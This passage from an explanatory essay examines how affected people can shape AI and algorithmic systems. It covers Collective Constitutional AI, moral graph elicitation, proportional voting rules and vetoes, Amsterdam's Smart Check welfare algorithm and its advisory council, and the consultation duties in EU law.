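But discussion favours people who are good at it. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that some citizens are better at putting their case in the calm, general terms that deliberation favours, and that others listen more readily to people of high status whatever they say. A benefit claimant like Ruth would face an official who regularly speaks at meetings as part of the job. She might say "It makes me feel sick" while the official presents a cost estimate, and the minutes would probably include the estimate but leave out her remark.

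Organisers can reduce this advantage in several ways. A moderator can give everyone a turn and treat a personal story as evidence. Claimants can meet on their own beforehand to decide what they want to say. Members can also vote in private before and after the discussion, so that the organisers can compare how each group's votes changed. If several claimants moved towards the officials' position and no official moved towards theirs, the facts or the officials' status may have persuaded them. The organisers should find out which before they report a consensus.

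A small panel can also easily miss a minority. If 2% of patients have had a dismissive doctor, as Marta did, a random panel of twelve patients has only a 22% chance of including even one of them. Reserving seats for these patients ensures that they are included, but if they hold two of the twelve seats, they can still lose every vote by ten to two.

*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a process that combines discussion with a rule designed to protect minorities. Participants first decide how the algorithm should balance individual votes against values they share. They review 30 project proposals at home, deliberate and vote. An algorithm then divides the money, and every participant gets a receipt showing how it spent their part of a virtual budget. The process extends the Method of Equal Shares, in which each voter controls an equal part of the budget and a project's supporters pool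 their parts to pay for it. If 100 residents have €100,000 to spend, 20 of them can fund a €20,000 project that the other 80 don't care about. This works well for a budget because people can divide it, but Ruth has no separate share of her municipality's decision about whether to check water meters at all.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Chatbot developers also combine conflicting opinions, usually by training a model on people's ratings of its answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, the trained model affects everyone's welfare as if it picked a rater at random for each question and followed that person's choice. The developer is then in effect holding an unannounced vote in which only the people it hired to rate answers take part.

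In constitutional AI, the developer writes principles and trains the model to prefer answers that fit them. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting the public write the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults who had some familiarity with generative AI and roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region.

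Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After voting on at least 30, they could add their own. The researchers provided 21 examples to start the process. They removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that training could not implement, which left 275 statements. Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted.

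To choose the principles, the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the larger group makes up two thirds of participants, a statement supported by 95% of that group and 60% of the smaller one has 83% support overall but scores only 0.57. Huang and colleagues intended this to guard against a tyranny of the majority. The effective threshold was 0.723, which gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the one Anthropic already used. They based the threshold on the length of Anthropic's document to make the two comparable, not on a view about how much dissent is too much.

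The researchers reworded the winning statements as instructions to form the public's constitution, then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of one test and did about as well in language and mathematics.

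It is less clear whether the model followed the public's principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. In early 2025, *C3AI* (2025) still described how far such models follow a specific principle as an open question.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is a little unfair, because the scoring method requires broad support in both groups, but the objection is right about small minorities. Suppose 20 of the 1,002 participants would suffer from a principle and reject it, while everyone else agrees with it. If these 20 are spread evenly across the two groups, the principle scores about 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96, as high as the most popular statement in the experiment. The software groups people who vote alike on many statements, so it may not group people who share one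 serious risk but little else. Organisers could fix this by making the 20 people a third group before the voting starts, so that their unanimous rejection would bring the score down to about zero.

Fluent speakers have less of an advantage on Polis than in a meeting, because nobody can interrupt or reply. But vague statements get wide support, because people can agree with them for different reasons. One of the resulting principles was that the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities".

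### Moral graph elicitation

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman mention that principle as a warning in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They also object to averaging values or choosing the most popular ones. People's values depend on their situation, so an average loses information about when each value applies. People also learn, and a vote favours what most of them think now over what a few have already worked out.

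In their alternative, moral graph elicitation, participants judge which values are wiser. Their 2024 paper reports a trial with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics. Each participant considered how a chatbot should respond to one of three users: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone asking about weapons at the January 6 riot. The researchers' GPT-4 chatbot interviewed each participant and wrote a values card.

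Participants then read short stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's, and said whether that person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best value for each situation, they used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. If people judge "help her find her own words" wiser than "offer several viewpoints", and a third value wiser still, part of the support for the second value also counts towards the third.

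One result bears on the minority objection. The researchers found 60 conversations with women who had had or considered an abortion. The value these women expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank order as more participants took part, but fell slightly in a plain vote count. So people who haven't had an experience may recognise the wisdom of those who have. If so, Marta's wish to be believed could win support from patients who have never been doubted. However, this is only one value in one scenario, and every arrow still needed majority agreement.

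The interviews probably help less articulate people, because the chatbot keeps asking questions until it can write a card. In the end, 97% of participants got one, including some who began with a slogan. But GPT-4 also wrote the stories, and it was told to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Well-told stories might persuade people that almost any change is progress, so it would be useful to test equally good stories that present the reverse changes as progress.

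Participants rated the process above Polis on every question the researchers considered relevant, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place. The paper concedes that some conflicts are about power, with a winner and a loser, and that the method cannot resolve them. For these, it suggests building separate models for different people or using another method, such as voting. The water check is probably one of these conflicts. A moral graph might help the municipality decide how to speak to Ruth about her meter, but she and the taxpayers could agree on every value in it and still want different things.

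### Proportional rules, floors and vetoes

More recent research tries to build protection for minorities into the rule itself. One target is the usual practice of averaging people's weights. Suppose 70% of voters want to favour large food pantries and 30% want just as strongly to favour small ones. If we score the first preference as +1 and the second as −1, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the algorithm favours the larger pantry every time.

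Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose that a group with 30% of the voters should agree with at least 30% of an algorithm's comparisons over time. They prove that a single fixed set of weights can achieve this, provided that the cases vary evenly in all directions. Each person's weights form an arrow, and the *angular mean* is the arrow with the smallest total squared angle to everyone else's. In the pantry example, the two groups' arrows are 180° apart. If the compromise is x degrees from the majority's arrow, it should minimise

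0.7x² + 0.3(180 − x)²

The answer is x = 54°. The share of comparisons on which two arrows agree is 1 − angle/180, so the answer matches the majority in 1 − 54/180 = 70% of comparisons and the minority, which is 126° from the answer, in 30%.

The result is elegant, but when groups are exactly opposed, an arrow 54° from the majority's must point partly towards a factor that neither group cares about. The minority therefore wins mostly when two pantries are of similar size, which is when it has least to gain.

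The choice of average made almost no difference on the original food-rescue data, because the participants broadly agreed. Baharav and colleagues also tested the rules on people's choices about who should receive a kidney, keeping only the two factors that people disagreed on most. The ordinary average left the worst-served person with less than a third of their proportional share, while the angular mean gave everybody at least three times theirs. With 404 voters, however, one person's proportional share means that the rule agrees with them on one comparison in 404. Proportional rules base a group's share on its size, so a 2% minority that bears all the harm is entitled to agreement on 2% of comparisons.

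A welfare floor instead bases the decision on harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a developer can maximise total welfare without letting anyone fall below a set level. Suppose that, compared with the present queue, the full triage model makes 950 patients better off by 4 points each and 50 patients with a psychiatric diagnosis worse off by 10 points each. The limited model makes the 950 better off by 2 points each and the 50 better off by 1 point each.

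- Full model: 950 × 4 − 50 × 10 = 3,300 points
- Limited model: 950 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 1,950 points

A hospital that looks only at the total will choose the full model. If it sets a floor of zero, so that nobody may end up worse off than today, it has to choose the limited one. It would make the same choice if it gave each of the 50 patients three and a half times the weight of anyone else. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, a floor works like extra weight for exactly the people who would otherwise fall below it.

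Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors using the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. When the researchers maximised total welfare, some people ended up worse off than if the chatbot had chosen between answers at random. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. A hospital would also have to measure each patient's gains and losses on a common scale, which is much harder than collecting rankings. The researchers acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and floors has a lot of power, but they don't say who should set them.

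Vetoes don't need such a scale. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) cites the economist Hervé Moulin's proportional veto principle of 1981, which lets a group block a share of the options roughly proportional to its share of the votes. With three options, any group with more than a third of the votes can block one. In the vote on the triage model, the five team members could block A and the four data subjects could block C, which leaves B. The two advocates could not block any option, because this veto also depends on the size of the group.

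To protect a small group, the hospital has to give it a veto that doesn't depend on its size and covers only matters that mainly concern the group. In the hospital survey, 24% of all patients object to the use of psychiatric history, but 60% of those with a psychiatric diagnosis do. A majority vote of all patients would keep the field, while a veto held by a majority of those with a diagnosis would remove it. The 40% of that group who did not object would then lose any accuracy the field adds to their scores, unless the system can read it only for patients who agree.

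## Whether consulting data subjects changes what a project does

A hospital can sample its patients fairly, ask them good questions, count their answers by a defensible rule and still build the model it had already planned. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this has happened, because few organisations publish both the advice they received and what they did about it. Amsterdam published a lot about Smart Check, an algorithm for screening welfare applications, and let journalists test the model.

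### Smart Check and the meaning of fairness

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced, and the investigation may delay the money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which came out of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

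The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and be right more often. They predicted that the system would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. They also wanted the system to be fair, partly because an algorithm for childcare benefits had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, a scandal that brought down the national government in 2021.

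The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of known addresses. It did not use gender or nationality.

To test the model for fairness, the city first had to define it. As Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains, officials chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that every group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. The first version of the model had these results:

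| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to people without Dutch citizenship by the city's definition, because they were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but it was unfair to Dutch citizens by the measure in the bottom row, because a larger share of the flags against them were mistakes. When one group's applications contain more errors than another's, narrowing the gap on one measure widens it on others. Choosing which measure to use was a choice between values, although it looks technical. The city preferred its definition because needless investigations harm people, and it thought the measure in the bottom row was mainly about efficiency.

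### The Participation Council's advice

Dutch law requires municipalities to let welfare recipients or their representatives advise on proposals at an early stage. In Amsterdam this was the job of the Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and advocates. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, and two more meetings followed.

In March 2022 the members advised the city to stop. They wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so they considered the algorithm disproportionate. The city's own account, which Open Research Amsterdam published in July 2024, reports this advice openly and lists the members' main concerns:

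| Concern | What the city did |
|---|---|
| Variables such as year of birth discriminate | Removed potentially discriminatory variables |
| The model uses too much personal data to find a few irregularities | Took more care to show responsible use, but kept the model |
| The city uses algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control | Entered Smart Check in a public register in 2023, and told the elected city council in the month the pilot was due to start |

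The Participation Council and the city both appealed to proportionality but meant different things by it. The Council objected that only about 30 of 1,000 applicants would be committing fraud, yet the model would score the other 970 as well. The city could reply that caseworkers already read all 1,000 applications, and that better screening would spare some of the 970 an investigation. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists proportionality among the advantages of Smart Check. More discussion might have clarified this disagreement, but the Participation Council stopped engaging with the project after six months.

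Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts the members would ever have approved. He told the journalists that there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefit system. Anke van der Vliet, a member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, partly confirms this, saying the members had distrusted the project from the start. But people who have been through such investigations may have good reasons for their distrust. If officials expected a refusal, they should have decided before the first meeting how they would respond.

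### Two accounts of the pilot

The city's analysts ran the first model in May 2022 and found that it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. To correct the bias by nationality, they reweighted the training data so that, among past applications that had deserved investigation, those from non-Western applicants counted for less and those from Western applicants counted for more. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared.

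In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. De Koning and others on the project wanted more time to refine it, perhaps a year. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023.

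The city's version is more favourable. Open Research Amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This contradicts the journalists on whether the model worked.

The journalists' version is easier to check because Lighthouse Reports published its code and the totals from its tests, whereas the city's summary contains no figures. City staff ran those tests on the real data, and Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that it had to trust them to do so correctly. It also explains that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. A comparison with an earlier period could mislead in either direction if the applicants had changed.

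Some of the poor performance may have been easy to fix. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will probably flag too many people, and a higher cutoff would have reduced the number. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The two accounts are closer on this point, since the city also concluded that it could not rule out discrimination.

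### How much the advice mattered

The Participation Council changed the model, because the city removed variables at its request. Its influence on the decision to stop is much less certain. According to the city's account, participation was crucial during development, and the concerns of the elected city councillors, who approved the decision in April 2024, reflected those of the Participation Council. But the councillors may have reached those concerns independently. Twenty months passed between the Participation Council's advice and the alderman's decision. Shortly before that decision, Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had been advising the city, also recommended stopping. The project team had also known since the first tests that it would have to stop if it could not correct the bias.

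The poor results also supported only some of the Participation Council's objections. Officials stopped Smart Check because it failed their own test. If the pilot had found more errors, flagged fewer people and treated every group equally, the city would probably have kept the model, even though anyone who thought it disproportionate to score all applicants would have been just as opposed.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was unhappy with the decision for another reason. The city had also measured its caseworkers for bias, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and foreigners. When the city stopped the pilot, it went back to relying on those caseworkers. "It's a bit like no decision," Berkers told the journalists. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing system discriminated, and added that the Participation Council had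 always said so.

She and other advocates wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living and the duty to document every change in a recipient's life. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Officials might have built such an algorithm if they had begun by asking welfare recipients what was wrong with the system.

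In January 2024 the elected city council abolished the Participation Council by repealing the ordinance that had established it. The stated reason was that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check.

A year later the city created a successor with six to twelve members. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam*, the city's executive appoints the members and must explicitly weigh any advice that arrives on time, but does not have to follow it. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join; the reason given in the explanatory notes is to give other people a turn. According to Gemeente Amsterdam, since October 2025 people with relevant experience or expertise can also join, with a target of at least six seats for welfare clients or their organisations.

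### Informing, consulting and deciding

A city that sends out leaflets and a city that lets residents block a plan can both say that residents participated. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, tried to end this confusion. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, an American anti-poverty programme, and had seen many officials use the word loosely. Her ladder has eight rungs, which she ordered by how much power people have over the result. The triage hospital could stop at any of them:

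| | Arnstein's rungs | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No participation | Manipulation, therapy | Managers hold a session to teach patients to trust the model |
| Informing | Informing | A poster in the waiting room explains the score |
| Consulting | Consultation, placation | Patients answer a survey or sit on an advisory panel |
| Deciding | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | The model may use psychiatric history only if a patients' panel agrees |

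Arnstein calls informing, consultation and placation "tokenism" when officials offer nothing more. People can speak, but cannot make sure that anyone acts on what they say. On the highest of these rungs, placation, people have a recognised role as advisers, but officials keep the right to decide. That describes the Participation Council fairly well. The elected city councillors were arguably a rung or two lower, since IJmker felt they were "being informed" about Smart Check and not asked to vote on it.

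Consultation can also mislead people who take it seriously. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted playgrounds for small children. Most of them did not know what else they could have had, and assumed a modest request was more likely to succeed. If someone had told them that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds much lower. If a hospital asks patients to choose between two versions of a triage model without telling them that the same money could pay for two nurses, their answers will have the same flaw.

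Arnstein herself pointed out several of the ladder's limits. Neither officials nor residents are a single bloc, and a real programme might have 150 rungs. The ladder also measures participants' power rather than their effect on a project. The Participation Council had no power over Smart Check but still got variables removed, while a panel with full control might approve whatever the experts recommend. A high rung is also a poor guide to fairness if the wrong people hold the power.

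### How often participants can change the goal or refuse the project

Reviews of participatory AI suggest that most projects consult. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined 80 research papers that described such projects and interviewed 12 of the researchers and practitioners behind them. In all 80, participants could influence the user interface. The projects gave them much less say over anything else:

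- In 8 projects, participants could contribute to technical choices such as the type of model, its features or its cutoff.
- In 8, they were there to help shape the system's scope and purpose.
- In 3, people from the community took part throughout the project.
- In none could they rule out AI as a solution.

The last figure may be skewed because the review covered only papers about designing an AI system, and a team that participants had talked out of using AI would probably never have written one. But the interviews are consistent with it, since participants could often discuss how an organisation would use AI but not whether it would. Of the 68 projects that asked people for their values or preferences, 57 met them only once.

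The practitioners mostly wanted to do better. They blamed short timelines, targets set by senior management and, at universities, the pressure to publish. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours of people's time, but argued this was still better than nothing. Another doubted that companies would change their plans because of what participants wanted.

*Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023) applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research and also found that most of it informs or consults participants. It adds that the wording of many papers hides how much power participants had. Companies may involve the public even less. In 2022 interviews summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, practitioners named 19 participation methods, but the researchers found that the industry hardly used any of them with the public.

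*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer collection of 131 participatory AI projects drawn from public documents, looks very different. People took part in formulating the problem in 85 of the projects, in training the model in 16, and in developing it in 9. Community-led projects were the largest category, with 39, and only 6 projects were public consultations.

This does not mean that practice has improved since 2023. To enter the collection, a project needed a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions. Mushkani excluded projects that only tested a system on users, and warns that the figures do not show how common each kind of participation is. If 5% of 2,000 projects let people help set the goal, a collection of projects chosen for such influence could include all 100 of them, and a reader might conclude that this was normal.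 The collection does show that people can take part before a team has settled on a goal, which makes it harder for a team to claim otherwise.

Designers in other fields seem to involve people for longer. *Participatory design* (Wacnik, Daly and Verma, 2024) reviewed 88 articles, and in 65 of them stakeholders took part in several stages of the design. In Delgado and colleagues' review, the teams on only 18 of the 80 AI projects met the same participants more than once. The two reviews counted different things, so the true gap may be smaller.

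### Participation for show

Consulting people without giving them any influence can be worse than leaving them alone. It takes their time and lets the organisers claim support they do not have. Arnstein quotes a woman tired of surveys, who said the interviewer got $3 an hour while her own washing did not get done that day. *Power to the People?* (2022) traces the problem to colonial governments, which ruled through local chiefs and used this appearance of participation to claim legitimacy.

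Ajmani and colleagues report that Corbett and her co-authors found numerous papers in which AI researchers treated participants' opinions as a fault to correct. A hospital would do the same if it responded to patients' fears about psychiatric records only with a leaflet on why those fears were mistaken. The fears might be mistaken, but the patients would have had no influence on the hospital's model.

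The city took the Smart Check consultation seriously enough to change the model and report the advice to stop. But a short description of a consultation can easily become advertising. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* presents the project as an example of involving citizens and mentions the Participation Council's "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. The entry omits that this input included a request to stop.

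A public record of what participants asked for would make this harder. An organisation could still refuse every request, but the refusals would be public. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that links people's contributions to changes in an AI system or its governance. It would also state when an expert or intermediary spoke for the people affected. For Smart Check, one entry might read "remove year of birth: done" and another "stop the project: refused", with the city's reasons.

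### Legal duties to ask

Under the GDPR, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. A hospital that trains a triage model on 200,000 health records would have to do one. The hospital would have to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and plan how to reduce them.

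Article 35(9) also requires the organisation to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate". This is the closest the GDPR comes to a general right to take part in decisions about a project. It applies before processing starts, when people can still affect the design, whereas consent usually comes after somebody else has designed the project.

Christofi, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Where are the Missing Data Subjects?*, explain why the duty to consult data subjects is weak. The law does not specify when consultation is appropriate, so organisations largely decide for themselves and have little reason to complicate the assessment. They can also cite commercial interests, public interests or security as a reason not to consult, even where they could have blacked out the confidential parts. Regulators expect an organisation to record why it did not consult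 people, or why it went against their answers. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But an organisation with a plausible reason on file runs little risk of one, and an organisation that asks everybody and then ignores their answers has met the article's requirements.

The best available figures on compliance come from EU institutions, which follow a parallel regulation with a similar clause. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) reports that, of the 79 impact assessments their data protection supervisor examined, only 3 documented any consultation of data subjects' representatives, while 45 documented advice from the institution's data protection officer. Some institutions may have consulted people without recording it, and hospitals or companies may behave differently. Even so, 3 out of 79 is very low for bodies that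 ought to know the law well. In 37 assessments, the institution also failed to assess the risks to data subjects' rights properly, often because it had concentrated on information security.

Article 35(9) still applied in autumn 2026, when EU governments had agreed only on their negotiating position for changes to the GDPR. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board published a draft template for impact assessments and invited comments until 9 June (Liebermann, 2026, *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*). The template could make a practical difference, because García Sánchez found that bad templates reliably produce bad assessments. A template could require organisations to state whom they asked, what those people said and what changed as a result, so that regulators could easily spot a missing answer.

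Article 27 of the AI Act also requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to do a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. Banks that use AI to score people's creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life or health insurance must do one too. Each assessment must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, how humans will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

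The article does not require them to consult anyone in those groups. Only a recital, which explains the law but creates no duty, suggests that they could involve representatives of affected people "where appropriate". The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027 at the latest, so an organisation needs to check which date applies to its system.

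Neither EU law would have forced Amsterdam to stop in March 2022. The city had done data protection and human rights impact assessments and had consulted people the algorithm might affect. The Dutch law behind the Participation Council is stronger in one respect, because it requires municipalities to let welfare clients give unsolicited advice and put subjects on the agenda. But it also leaves the decision to the municipality.

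### The case for and against a veto

A team can ignore non-binding advice when it disagrees most with the people it consulted. The Participation Council got its way on individual variables but not on the question that mattered most to its members. With a veto, it could have prevented the pilot and the needless investigations the pilot caused.

A veto may also improve projects that nobody blocks. A team that needs people's agreement has a reason to ask them early and offer them something they want. Amsterdam's welfare department might have proposed simpler forms along with the algorithm, or begun with de Zwart's idea of finding people who were missing out on benefits. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues for enforceable powers on similar grounds. It cites urban planning research that found that, without such powers, officials or other interests can take over a participatory process.

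The most serious objection is Berkers's. A veto protects whatever exists already, and what exists may be worse. If the model had worked as planned, fewer people would have faced needless investigations, and a veto would have denied them that. Most of those people were not on the Participation Council, which had 15 members in a city with around 35,000 welfare recipients. Taxpayers also had a stake. And an alderman has to answer to an elected council, whereas nobody can vote out the members of an advisory panel. (The last point would carry more weight if the elected council had heard about Smart Check before the month in which the pilot was due to start.)

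A veto can also fail in practice. An executive that appoints the people who hold the veto can choose ones who will not use it. If they are independent, a few determined members may hold up a good project to win something unrelated. Arnstein knew of such problems. According to the American Planning Association's summary of *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, she listed criticisms of citizen control and still argued for it.

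Much of this disagreement is about how often each side would be wrong. Suppose a municipality plans ten data projects, four of which would do more harm than good. A panel with a veto blocks three of the harmful projects and two of the six useful ones. If the municipality would otherwise have carried out all ten, the veto is worth having as long as a harmful project does more than two thirds as much harm as a useful one does good.

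Now suppose that the municipality listens well. After hearing the panel's advice, it would drop two of those three harmful projects even without a veto, and none of the useful ones. The veto then stops only one more harmful project while still blocking two useful ones, so it is worth having only if a harmful project does more than twice as much harm as a useful one does good. The case for a veto is therefore strongest where officials listen badly. None of the reviews of participatory AI measured how often panels or officials make such mistakes. Data & Society (2023) cites evidence from several fields that well-run public participation helps to avert harm and sometimes leads to a project being rejected. That evidence supports involving people, but it does not show that they need a veto.

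One option between advice and a full veto is a delaying veto, under which the panel's objection stops a project unless the elected council overrides it in a public vote. In Amsterdam, a delaying veto would have brought Smart Check before the city councillors in the spring of 2022, about a year before they heard of it. They might have approved it, but they would have had to explain why 3% was enough.

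Another is a pause trigger, a condition agreed in advance that automatically halts a project. Amsterdam had an informal version, since everyone on the team knew that uncorrected bias would end the project. It worked, but the city both chose the condition and judged whether the model met it. If welfare recipients had helped write the conditions, they might have added that the pilot must stop if the model flagged more people than caseworkers did. By the journalists' figures, that condition would also have stopped the pilot.

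Whatever power a panel has, it should compare the proposed system with the one already in use. For Smart Check, the members would have needed both the caseworkers' error rates and the model's, and the right to demand changes to both. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 the city had postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.
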